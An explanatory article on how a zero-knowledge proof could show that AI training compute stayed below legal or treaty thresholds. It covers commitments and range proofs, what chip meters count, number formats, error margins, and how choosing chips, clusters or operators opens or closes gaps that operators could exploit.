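# What a private proof of AI compute compliance should assert: chips, time windows and totals

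## What a private below-threshold proof says, and to whom

An AI model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Governments have begun to write rules based on this total. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the main reasons: compute is an indicator of how capable a model will be, and the biggest training runs leave a large physical footprint because they occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Dangerous and useful models are trained on the same hardware, and their training runs differ at most in code and data. FLOP is only an approximate measure of danger, and *Recital 111* (European Commission) calls for the EU's threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with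 benchmarks.

As of late 2026, laws in the European Union, California and New York attach duties to models above a compute threshold but do not cap compute. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* as of 27 July 2026. California's act on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold in the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency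 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap training compute, reportedly at 10^24 FLOP, and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use.

Under the existing laws, the developer supplies the number that determines whether a model is above or below the threshold. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement relies on self-reporting because there is not yet a technical way to verify a training run. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list verifying compute workloads as an unsolved problem. California's legislators told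 the state's Department of Technology to review the legal definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer can tell who falls under them.

The prover is the operator who makes the claim, either a developer or the owner of a data centre. The verifier is whoever wants to know whether the claim is true. Shavit considers two such relationships: a government overseeing companies inside its borders, and states overseen by each other or by an international body under an agreement.

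A prover will not want to demonstrate compliance by handing over its usage logs. An article in the security-policy magazine War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare any training run above a set size. According to the article, a monitor checking compliance would also learn how fast a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. The article cites the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and every inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. Companies have similar worries about trade secrets, which both the California and the New York acts let them redact from what they publish. A neutral inspector could see everything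 and report only "compliant" or "not compliant", but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) observes that it is extremely hard to find a body that all the major powers would trust with that job.

### The simplest proof

A zero-knowledge proof is a way to avoid relying on a neutral inspector. In this cryptographic procedure, the prover convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For a compute limit, the simplest version has four steps, starting at the chip and ending with a yes-or-no answer.

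The proof starts with a usage counter, a meter on or near each chip that records the chip's work and signs the reading. Time is divided into epochs (for example, an hour each), the shortest intervals for which the counter gives separate readings. Let $c_i(t)$ be the number of FLOP that chip $i$ did in epoch $t$.

The counter then seals the reading in a commitment, a value that the prover cannot later change and the verifier cannot read. A convenient kind is the Pedersen commitment. The counter draws a random number $r_i(t)$ and computes

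$$C_i(t) = g^{c_i(t)}\,h^{r_i(t)}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are two public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of $g$ gives $h$. The random number hides the reading. The missing knowledge about $g$ and $h$ stops the prover from finding a different reading that fits the same $C_i(t)$. The counter signs $C_i(t)$, together with the chip's identity and the epoch, and gives the operator the reading and the random number to keep. It has to sign the sealed value, because the verifier could not check a signature on a bare reading without seeing the reading (or else the proof would have to check the signature internally, which costs more).

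Next comes the total, and here the verifier needs no help. Multiplying Pedersen commitments adds up what is inside them:

$$\prod_{i,t} C_i(t) = g^{T}\,h^{R}$$

with $T$ the sum of all the readings and $R$ the sum of all the random numbers. From the signed commitments alone the verifier now holds a commitment to the total, still sealed.

The prover must still show that $T$ is no larger than the public bound $B$. The verifier divides $g^B$ by the commitment to $T$ to get a commitment to the gap, $B - T$. The prover then supplies a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies below a stated bound, to show that the gap lies between 0 and $2^n - 1$ for some suitable $n$. In the classic construction, the prover commits to $n$ binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the gap.

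If two chips give readings of 3, 5, 4 and 2 over two epochs and the bound is 20, the total is 14 and the gap is 6. The gap can be written in five binary digits as 00110, so the proof succeeds. If the total were 23, the gap would be −3. The group's exponents wrap around at a very large prime $p$, so −3 is the same as $p - 3$, which is hundreds of binary digits long and cannot be written in five. For a bound of 10^26, 87 binary digits are enough.

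The wrap-around is also why the counter should make the commitments itself. An operator that committed to its own readings could include a false reading of −10^24 to cancel out a day's computation, unless it also had to give a range proof for every reading.

Cryptographers call this a commit-and-prove argument. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which applies one to billing for language-model services, sets out two conditions. The hidden values must satisfy the stated relation, and they must be the values inside the public commitments. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers proofs of training for a much simpler family of models, defines soundness and zero knowledge. Soundness means that a prover who produces a valid proof must know hidden values that satisfy the relation. Zero knowledge means that the verifier's transcript leaks nothing except that such values exist. Together, these properties mean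 the verifier learns that the statement encoded by the relation is true, and nothing else.

All of this takes far less computation than proving the training itself. Proving a sum of counter readings requires only the addition and one range proof, whatever the chips were doing. To prove the training, the prover has to write the computation as algebraic constraints, and a single matrix multiplication becomes a great many constraints. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a system that needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Peigné and colleagues think this overhead comes from current methods and estimate that a deployable proof of concept for large-scale pre-training is about 36 months away.

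This saving depends on trusting the meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of monitoring by electricity use, explicitly assumes that the operator controls the workload, number formats and clock speeds but cannot forge the meter's trace. It also assumes that the computation the operator declares really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. If the readings are signed, the verifier also has to know that the signing key is inside a genuine counter. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* handles the equivalent problem by remote attestation, in which the verifier sends a fresh challenge and the device answers with a signed statement that ties its key to an approved program.

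If the hardware is trusted that far, it could also add up the compute. Petrie and colleagues propose a tamper-proof processor next to each AI chip. These processors would combine their records and sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without giving the exact figure. Blockchain payments involve a similar choice between a signature and a proof. *GasLiteAA* (2026) tests rules under which a user's spending so far today, plus the new fee, must stay within a daily limit, and compares zero-knowledge proofs of compliance with a plain signature from an off-chain checker. Proving 1,000 operations under one of the rules took over 937 seconds. For a compute limit, choosing a signature or a proof changes the computation required and what one must trust, but not the claim itself.

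### The general statement

That claim, which cryptographers call the statement, has the form

$$\sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{t \in W} c_i(t) \;\le\; B$$

The statement means that the chips in the set $S$ did at most $B$ computation in total over the epochs in the period $W$. A law or treaty usually sets $B$, but whoever drafts the statement has to make four other choices.

What the proof means depends on which operations $c$ counts. California and New York count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's text mentions only floating-point operations, so a single meter reading may not work for all three. It also depends on whether the set $S$ includes every chip the operator controls, the chips in one building, or only those with a working counter. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the security features his scheme needs.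 The period $W$ may be a week, a year or the whole life of the chips.

The remaining choice is whether the sum runs over all the work the chips did or only over one training run. The legal thresholds apply to a model, and in California and New York the count takes in later fine-tuning as well. A counter measures a chip's work and has no record of what the work was for. To state a bound on one run, the formula needs a further factor:

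$$\sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{t \in W} m_i(t)\,c_i(t) \;\le\; B$$

where $m_i(t)$ is the share of chip $i$'s work in epoch $t$ that belonged to the run. Someone has to supply those shares and someone has to check them. The all-work sum avoids the problem, and it does imply a bound on any run that took place wholly on those chips and within that period. But it can fail an innocent operator.

An example fleet of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, does 10^19 FLOP per second at full speed, or 8.64 × 10^23 a day. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 10^25 in 11.6 days and 10^26 in 116 days. These are minimum times, because real clusters lose some time to faults and communication. An operator who rented out the whole fleet to small customers and trained nothing of its own would still exceed a 10^25 FLOP bound on all work in under two weeks at full speed.

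### A sound proof of a weak statement

Suppose the verifier cares about the 10^25 FLOP threshold and chooses the statement "these 10,000 chips did at most 10^25 FLOP between Monday and Sunday". The counters are genuine and the cryptography is flawless. The example fleet sends a proof every week, and the verifier accepts each one.

The proofs are worthless because the fleet can do only 6.05 × 10^24 FLOP in seven days at full speed, well short of the bound, so the statement is true whatever the operator does. Anyone who knows the number of chips and their top speed could work this out without a proof. The operator can devote the whole fleet to one training run, pass 10^25 FLOP in the second week and 10^26 in the seventeenth, and still have a valid proof for every week.

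If the period is thirty days and everything else stays the same, the fleet's capacity is 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP, and an accepted proof now rules out an average above 39 per cent of the chips' full speed. The mathematics is identical in the two cases, and soundness holds in both, because it guarantees that the proved statement is true whether or not it was worth proving.

How much this matters depends on the prover. An honest developer who submits weekly proofs does no harm by it. Shavit assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a prover who may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes an operator who refuses inspection outright, since the refusal is visible and the remedy is political or legal. It includes an operator who works out everything the statement permits and plans the training run to fit. Shavit adds that the adversary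 may be a government with skilled hackers and the means to tamper with hardware, software and supply chains, which affects how far to trust the counters. Even with perfect counters, though, a covert adversary could exploit gaps in the statement.

Against such a prover, the largest amount of compute that an accepted proof could conceal matters far more than the average. For the thirty-day statement, applied once, that maximum is 10^25 FLOP on the listed chips in the listed month, plus any amount on other chips or in other months. For the weekly statement, it is as much as the fleet can physically do. A covert adversary with any say in the drafting will push for the weekly statement, and may have a respectable reason, such as faster reporting.

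## What the meter counts

The sums so far took the reading $c_i(t)$ as given, but commercial chips do not supply it in a form a verifier could rely on. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), these chips have no tamper-evident way to monitor use, and software with administrator rights on the host machine can reset, forge or suppress their counters. The meter's designer must choose which physical quantity to record, and each candidate errs in its own direction. A meter that reads too low can let a violation through, while one that reads too high can fail people who did nothing wrong.

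### What a chip can report

The most direct choice is to count the arithmetic operations the chip executes. AI chips already have performance counters for this, which engineers use for debugging. For a secure meter, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a counter that only goes up and keeps its value when the power goes off. Permanent memory is slow and wears out, so the paper suggests saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor to save the last value if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each save and drop most of an hour's work from the record, unless the counter added a full hour's worth at every restart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate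 of 18 months to 4 years to build it and another 4 years to deploy it widely.

A count of executed operations usually overstates training work, because chips do arithmetic that the training algorithm doesn't require. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size tiles and fill incomplete tiles at the edges with zeros, which they multiply like any other numbers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) measured the excess at NVIDIA. For well-aligned matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, the chips executed 2 to 3 per cent more operations than the textbook count on average, and about 9 per cent more at worst. For matrices smaller than 512, the excess could pass 50 per cent.

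An operation meter can also undercount if it measures only part of the chip. Pedersen and colleagues' meter multiplies the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) are busy by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. It leaves out the chip's other arithmetic units, which do a negligible share of ordinary AI work, but an operator could move work onto them to hide it. On NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, these units can do 256 operations per cycle in each processing block, against 4,096 on the tensor cores. The meter could therefore miss up to a sixteenth of the peak rate, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in thirty days on the example fleet.

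Clock cycles are easier to count. Multiplying them by the most operations a chip can do per cycle gives a ceiling on its work, and the ceiling drops when the chip slows down to save power or stay cool. The clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, so the ceiling overstates the work, often greatly. The meter also has to count every cycle rather than sample the clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues found that clock speed can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, and the standard monitoring tool reports the speed at a single instant. An operator who knew the sampling times could slow the chip only at those times.

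Counting chip-hours needs no new hardware, because cloud companies already record them for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) judges these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. That protection depends on the provider and the customer being different parties. A developer with its own data centre keeps its own records, and the verifier would need signed readings or inspections to trust them. Like cycles, chip-hours include idle time, so they overstate the work done.

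A verifier can measure energy outside the chip, on the power feed, where the operator's software has no access. Converting joules into operations is difficult. Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in proportion to work, and Ansari knows of no published study of false alarms in power-based detection of training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* concludes that power readings alone constrain hidden compute only weakly, and do so better when combined with other checks.

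Memory traffic, the data a chip moves to and from its memory, has the same difficulty. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations but involves only $3n^2$ numbers, so the operations per byte grow with $n$. An operator who kept large blocks of numbers on the chip and reused them would do far more arithmetic than the traffic suggested, while a job that shuffled data and did little arithmetic would do less. A statement therefore can't use a fixed ratio to convert bytes into operations, and memory traffic, like energy, works better as a cross-check than as $c_i(t)$.

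### Number formats

Even a perfect count of operations leaves out how many bits each number has. Chips can do arithmetic on 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and they work faster on the shorter ones. The tensor cores on NVIDIA's older A100 chip reach 156 trillion operations a second in a 32-bit format, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit.

Suppose the example fleet's chips follow the same pattern, with a 16-bit rate of 10^15 operations per second, and run at 30 per cent of peak for thirty days. The bound is 10^25. The last column weights each operation by its length in bits divided by 16.

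| Format | Peak rate per chip | Plain count | Bit-weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5 × 10^14 | 3.9 × 10^24, passes | 7.8 × 10^24, passes |
| 16-bit | 10^15 | 7.8 × 10^24, passes | 7.8 × 10^24, passes |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^25, fails | 7.8 × 10^24, passes |

The same chips, busy for the same time, pass or fail the plain count depending on the number format. The weighted count is the same in every row because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so it effectively measures how long the tensor cores were busy. Pedersen and colleagues' meter gives the same reading whatever the format and supplies a bit-weighted count directly. Converting that to a plain count requires establishing which formats the operator used.

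Bit-weighting would be reasonable in an agreement about hardware use, but it fits the European threshold badly because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count operations equally at any precision. With a weighted bound of 10^25, a fleet could do 2 × 10^25 operations in 8-bit and still pass, or 4 × 10^25 in a 4-bit format, which NVIDIA's newest chips support. If a model learns about as well from 8-bit arithmetic as from 16-bit, those extra operations are extra training, which the threshold is meant to track. Counting operations equally therefore seems better for a rule about capability.

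In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that when this information is missing and one chip runs jobs in several formats, the calculation should assume the peak rate of the smallest format and accept an overestimate. An operator who ran almost entirely 16-bit work, with a little 8-bit work on the same chips, would get a reading about twice the true figure.

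### Estimating a run from the chips or from the model

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute in either of two ways. The hardware-based formula is

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak rate of one chip and $U$ the average utilisation, meaning the fraction of the peak the chips achieved. The architecture-based method works from the model: the number of training passes times the operations in each pass. For large language models of the common dense type, in which every parameter takes part in every step, it simplifies to

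$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

with $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 comes from counting two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, on the forward pass through the model, and about twice as many on the backward pass that works out the corrections. Either way, the developer's best judgement should be that the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure.

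Take an imaginary run on the example fleet: a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. From the model,

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9.0 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Say the logs show that the run occupied all 10,000 chips for 26 days, or 2.25 million seconds, at 43 per cent of peak. From the chips,

$$10^4 \times 2.25 \times 10^6 \times 10^{15} \times 0.43 = 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

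The hardware figure is about 7 per cent higher. Padding and steps the developer had to repeat after a fault would account for some of that. Some could come from calculations the chips did twice to save memory, which the Commission lets developers leave out.

The formula from the model also has errors. It leaves out the work that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed one, a gap of about 6 per cent. The formula can also be far off for unusual designs. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 288 chips whose software reported 54 per cent utilisation when the hardware counters showed 26 per cent, because the software's formula did not account for one component of the model. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed and differed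 by a factor of two at most.

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation, partly because a developer need not disclose the model's design or the size of its dataset. A zero-knowledge proof could also hide these details if the prover committed to $P$ and $D$ and proved that $6PD$ is below the bound, but it would not show that the committed numbers match the run that took place. A prover could commit to a smaller model and fewer tokens, and the only way to prevent this is to prove the training itself, with the overhead described earlier. Signed readings from the chips don't have this problem, though they can't separate two jobs that share a chip.

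### Peak rate times time

The utilisation $U$ is the easiest number in the hardware formula to shade. Setting it to 1 removes it:

$$C_{\max} = N \cdot L \cdot H$$

The verifier needs only the number of chips, the hours and a public data sheet. If $H$ is the peak rate for the fastest format the chip supports, no workload can push the true count above $C_{\max}$. The operator can therefore under-report only by hiding chips or hours.

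Counting peak rate times time penalises honest operators by overstating their compute. It would put the 26-day run at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than double the European threshold, although the run did less than 10^25. The gap widens when chips sit idle. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters and found that training jobs averaged about 20 per cent utilisation over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 per cent they consider healthy. For such a fleet, peak rate times time would give about five times the actual compute.

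For a bound of 10^25 over thirty days, any operator with more than 3,858 of the example chips fails, even if every chip is idle. If the verifier uses the 8-bit peak rate, the limit is 1,929 chips. An operator can lower the reading only by switching chips off, and only if the counter can show that they were off. Such a statement in effect limits the size of the fleet, and the proof hides only the number of chips and how long they were on.

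An operator's peak rate multiplied by time makes a good first filter. Heim and colleagues propose using this kind of theoretical figure to find the few customers who could train a frontier model. They estimate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. An operator whose figure falls under the threshold could prove that and stop there. Operators above the threshold would need a meter that records actual work.

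### How far below the threshold

Let $L_{\text{law}}$ be the legal threshold, $x$ the true number of operations and $m$ the meter's reading. The proof guarantees $m \le B$, and the verifier wants $x \le L_{\text{law}}$. Two kinds of error come between them. One is proportional to the reading, a fraction $e$ of $m$. The other is proportional to what the chips could have done at full speed, a fraction $a$ of their capacity $K$ over the period. In the worst case $x = (1+e)\,m + aK$, so the bound must be no higher than

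$$B = \frac{L_{\text{law}} - aK}{1+e}$$

The meter may also read too high, so an honest operator has to stay some way below $B$ to be certain of passing. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a thirty-day period:

| Meter error, in either direction | Highest safe $B$ | True use certain to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the reading (the European margin) | 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| A factor of two | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
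| 2% of capacity, 10,000 chips | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 2% of capacity, 100,000 chips | 4.8 × 10^24 | none |

The European margin applies to a developer's own estimate. A developer who reports 9.9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.29 × 10^25 and still be within the guidelines. A proof with $B$ set at 10^25 would allow the same error. To be certain that the true figure is below the threshold, a verifier has to lower $B$ to 7.7 × 10^24, and an operator can then use only a little more than half the threshold and still be sure of passing.

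The 2 per cent rows use the accuracy Pedersen and colleagues report for their meter, which came within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation after they corrected for padding. This error is a share of the peak rate, so for a fleet at 20 per cent utilisation it is a tenth of the work done. For 100,000 chips over thirty days it is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, however little work the chips did. If a drafter keeps $B$ fixed while the list of chips grows, the meter's error will eventually be as large as the bound.

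For 10,000 chips, the gap on the unwatched arithmetic units lowers the bound by another 1.6 × 10^24, to 7.9 × 10^24.

The right size for $e$ and $a$ depends on what causes the error. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of chips and hundreds of hours, so a small allowance covers them. Bias does not cancel, and a covert adversary would look for workloads that make the meter read low and run those. A verifier therefore needs an allowance as large as the worst error an operator can cause on purpose. Pedersen and colleagues built their meter to find wasted capacity, so they had no reason to measure that error. The 2-point figure comes from controlled matrix multiplications that nobody had designed to fool the meter. Across 608 real training jobs, the correlation between the meter and the software's own figures was 0.78, and some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software.

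## Which chips the total covers

Each meter reads one chip, and whoever drafts the statement chooses the set of chips whose readings are added together, called $S$ in the general statement. $S$ can be as small as a single chip or as large as every chip in the countries that have signed a treaty. A bound of 10^25 FLOP over thirty days gives a way to compare these sizes. One example chip running at full speed does 2.59 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.

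### One chip

The operator can prove a separate statement for each chip. No chip comes near 10^25 FLOP by itself in a month, so the bound has to be far lower, and it amounts to a cap $r$ on the chip's average speed:

$$\sum_{t \in W} c_i(t) \;\le\; r\,T \quad \text{for every chip } i$$

Here $T$ is the length of the period in seconds. If $n$ chips all pass, together they did at most $n \times r \times T$ FLOP. To keep the example fleet of 10,000 chips under 10^25 FLOP in thirty days, $r$ must be at most 3.86 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 39 per cent of full speed.

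That figure is right only for 10,000 chips. If the operator buys another 10,000 and runs all 20,000 at 39 per cent, every chip still passes and the total is 2 × 10^25. The proofs don't limit the number of chips, $n$, so if the operator can add chips freely, no per-chip cap above zero limits the total.

The cap also fails users whose total compute is far below the bound. A university group that runs eight chips at full capacity for the month does 2.07 × 10^22 FLOP, about a 480th of the bound, and all eight chips fail. A company that runs 10,000 chips at 38 per cent of capacity does almost 10^25 FLOP, and its chips pass.

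A rate cap still has uses. It slows a large run, which gives a verifier longer to notice it. Capped at 39 per cent, the example fleet needs 30 days to reach 10^25 instead of 11.6. A chip can check its own cap without a network connection, because it needs only its own readings. A cap of zero lets an operator prove that chips it describes as spares in storage did no work. And if the verifier has a reliable count of the chips from another source, $n \times r \times T$ is a valid bound on the total without anyone adding up the readings.

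### One cluster

A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. The operator proves a bound for each cluster $K$:

$$\sum_{i \in K}\;\sum_{t \in W} c_i(t) \;\le\; B \quad \text{for every cluster } K$$

An operator with $k$ clusters can do up to $k \times B$. If the example fleet is one cluster, the statement limits it to 39 per cent of its capacity. If the operator divides the same chips into three clusters of about 3,333, each can do at most 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP in thirty days, so all three pass at full speed and the fleet does 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP.

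A cloud company with one big cluster and hundreds of customers would fail at 40 per cent use, even if no customer trained anything large. It could pass by putting the same machines in three buildings. The result therefore depends on the building plan and on how the drafter defines a cluster, and those definitions can differ widely.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and computing power. The order included a definition of such clusters to use until the Commerce Department wrote its own (Federal Register, 2023). The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues forbids clusters outside monitored facilities from exceeding a much smaller size. It measures size in H100-equivalents, where one equivalent is the 16-bit speed of one H100 (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second).

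| | US order of 2023 | Treaty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10^20 operations per second | more than 16 H100-equivalents (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second), or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory |
| What makes chips one cluster | same data centre, and links over 100 Gbit/s | same site, or links over 25 Gbit/s, or a network for working on tasks together |
| Example chips needed | 100,000 | 16 |
| Time for a cluster of that size to do 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 20 years |

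The example fleet is a tenth of the size the order covered and about 630 times the size the treaty draft allows without monitoring.

Under the order, every condition had to hold, so an owner who moved half the machines to a second data centre, or linked them at 90 Gbit/s, had no cluster to report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the networking figure in the Commerce Department's later proposed rule as over 300 Gbit/s, so machines with 200 Gbit/s links would count as a cluster under the order but not under the rule.

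In the treaty draft, any one of the links between chips is enough to count them as one cluster. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They chose 16 H100s because few individuals own that many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025) and because the limit would make a forbidden run on unmonitored machines impractically slow. A cluster at the limit would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's cap on training, or one year in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

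An inspector can check a building or measure a cable, but to apply the draft's last alternative, a network for working on tasks together, the inspector would need to know what work the chips do. That alternative is also the one needed to cover an operator who keeps many small groups of chips at different addresses.

### Splitting a run between clusters

Until recently, distance alone made such an arrangement useless for training a large model, because the chips had to combine their updates to the model after every step, which required the fast links inside a data centre.

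Low-communication training removes much of that traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange a compressed record of how their copies have changed, average the changes and carry on. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that these methods often cut the traffic between copies by as much as a factor of 500. In one run over the internet, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper calls a run distributed if one organisation directs all the sites, and decentralised if volunteers supply the chips and nobody is in charge. The difference matters for a proof because a decentralised run may have no single prover.

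These methods change where a developer can do the computation but, as Kryś and colleagues stress, they do not reduce how much computation the run needs. A sum over all the sites would still show the run's full size, but separate sums for each cluster would not.

Banks met the same problem with cash. In the United States, a bank must report a cash transaction above $10,000, so a customer with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 instead. If the bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day are by or on behalf of the same person, it must treat them as one, even if the customer used different branches. The customer could also go to three different banks, none of which would see more than $9,000. To cover that case, the law makes it a crime, known as structuring, to split up transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

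Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for the AI equivalent, in which a developer divides a training run into smaller jobs and runs them in parallel with different cloud providers. A proof can add compute by operator across clusters, just as a bank adds by customer across branches. But there is a gap between cloud providers, as there is between banks, because each provider's billing records, as Ansari notes, don't cover other providers' customers or machines that a developer owns. Closing that gap takes shared records or a law against splitting, and such a law depends on the developer's purpose, which no sum of meter readings can prove.

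Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed every compute threshold in current law, as well as the treaty draft's cap, using only sites too small to require registration. However, the simulation's largest cases extrapolate far beyond any published run of this kind.

Rahman recommends a register of chips with checks on their location, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on memory as well as speed. The memory limit matters because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so an operator who chooses chips with a lot of memory for their speed can train a larger model without crossing a limit on speed alone. A limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, forces the operator either to train a smaller model or to split each copy across sites, which brings back much of the traffic between them. Rahman estimates that this would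 raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half, which would make evasion more expensive but not prevent it. The current treaty draft already includes the memory limit.

An operator that splits its chips across more sites needs more staff, any of whom could report it, so whistleblowing becomes more effective. Rahman suggests rewarding reports of illegal training, and points to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act as a model. That bill, which has passed the Senate, would reward people who report illegal chip exports. He rates such programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against states. He advises against capping bandwidth or monitoring internet traffic, because ordinary connections are fast enough for this kind of training and encryption hides what they carry.

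### One operator

If $S_o$ is every chip that operator $o$ controls, the statement is

$$\sum_{i \in S_o}\;\sum_{t \in W} c_i(t) \;\le\; B$$

Moving machines between buildings no longer helps the operator get around the cap, because the fleet is limited to 10^25 FLOP for the month however it is wired. The three-cluster arrangement that allowed 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP now fails. Low-communication training doesn't help either, provided all the sites belong to the same operator and are included in the total.

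A total that covers all of an operator's chips would make it hard for large operators to pass, even if they train nothing. A cloud company with a million example chips would pass only if they averaged less than three hours' work each in the month. Serving models to users also counts towards the total, so a popular service could exceed the limit without any training.

The drafter also has to say who counts as the operator. Suppose a developer owns no chips and uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three cloud companies, for a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If each total covers one chip owner, the run is divided among three totals and mixed with other customers' work. If each total covers one customer, the cloud companies have to assign every chip-hour to an account, as they already do for billing, and find out who is behind each account. Otherwise the developer could split the run among accounts opened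 through subsidiaries. Banking rules use the phrase "by or on behalf of" for the same reason.

If the bound applies to each customer, each of the three cloud companies could seal the customer's usage in a commitment, and the verifier could multiply the three commitments to get a commitment to the total. The customer would need all three readings and their random numbers to prove that the total is within the bound, but no company would have to see another's figures. This works only if the companies use the same two group elements and identify customers in the same way.

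### All operators together

Operators can also help each other. Three companies could each contribute 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a shared run, prove truthfully that they stayed under 10^25, and end with a model trained on 2.7 × 10^25. Shavit thinks this especially likely between countries, because a government could order several firms to take part. His answer is to treat every operator as one large prover. For a jurisdiction or a treaty with operators $o$, that gives

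$$\sum_{o}\;\sum_{i \in S_o}\;\sum_{t \in W} c_i(t) \;\le\; B$$

Lending chips between members now makes no difference, because each chip's work counts toward the same sum whoever used it. The whole group can do at most $B$ of work on the chips in the sum and still pass, plus whatever its members do on other chips.

It is hard to choose $B$ for a pooled total. Shavit's planning figure is ten million AI chips worldwide. If they were all example chips, they could do 2.59 × 10^28 FLOP in thirty days. A pooled bound of 10^25 FLOP would limit the world's AI chips to about 0.04 per cent of capacity, which would block nearly every honest use. If the treaty allowed 30 per cent of capacity instead, the bound would be 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for more than 700 training runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

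A pooled total can limit how much AI computing a country or alliance does, and slow its growth, but one can learn almost nothing from it about any one run. Shavit's scheme treats all operators as one prover to sample chips for inspection from the whole stock, and that sampling does not require a common budget.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for limits on advanced AI, would have operators report their computation to a national agency and to an office of a new international agency. Later the hardware would report directly to the international office as well as to the operator. If the counters sealed their readings, the international office could multiply the commitments to get a sealed total for the whole treaty. Proving that this total is below $B$ would be awkward because no single operator knows the sum of everyone's readings or the sum of everyone's random numbers. The operators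 would have to produce the range proof jointly or trust someone with those numbers.

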